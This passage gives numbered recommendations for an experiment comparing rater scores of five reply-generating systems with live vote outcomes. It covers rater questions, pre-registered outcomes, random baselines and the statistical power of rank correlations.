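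5. Ask raters how good each reply is and, separately, how well they expect it to score. Otherwise, a difference in taste can look like a failed prediction. GuessTheKarma supports this step directly: players' own preferences matched the votes 54.0% of the time, while their predictions matched 60.6% of the time. The images were human posts, so the gain might be different for generated replies. Separate questions should cover accuracy and harm.

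6. Choose one live outcome in advance, such as the score after four days. If the team waits for the results, it can pick whichever measure supports its favourite system. This is a real temptation, since the GIF trial's votes and reply counts pointed in different directions.

7. Post the five systems' replies in equal random shares, from the same account and after the same delay, and include a trivial baseline such as a random stock reply. Thompson sampling would give the fewest replies to the losing systems, which are the ones that a test for rank reversals most needs to measure. Without a random baseline, nobody would have known that the CLIP variant did worse than chance. For counterspeech, the team also needs a group that gets no reply, to show whether answering does harm.

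8. Report the rank correlation between ratings and votes, along with its uncertainty. The team can estimate the effect of measurement error by repeatedly resampling its raters and replies and recalculating the correlation.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing five systems can't show much about whether ratings predict votes in general. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with the raters' order, and a lower correlation could easily be chance. With ten systems, a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the trial would need some 15,400 replies. A team that only wants to know whether votes can reverse the raters' order needs fewer replies. It can post 1,540 from each of two systems that raters clearly rank in one order, which would usually be enough to detect a 15% difference in the opposite direction.
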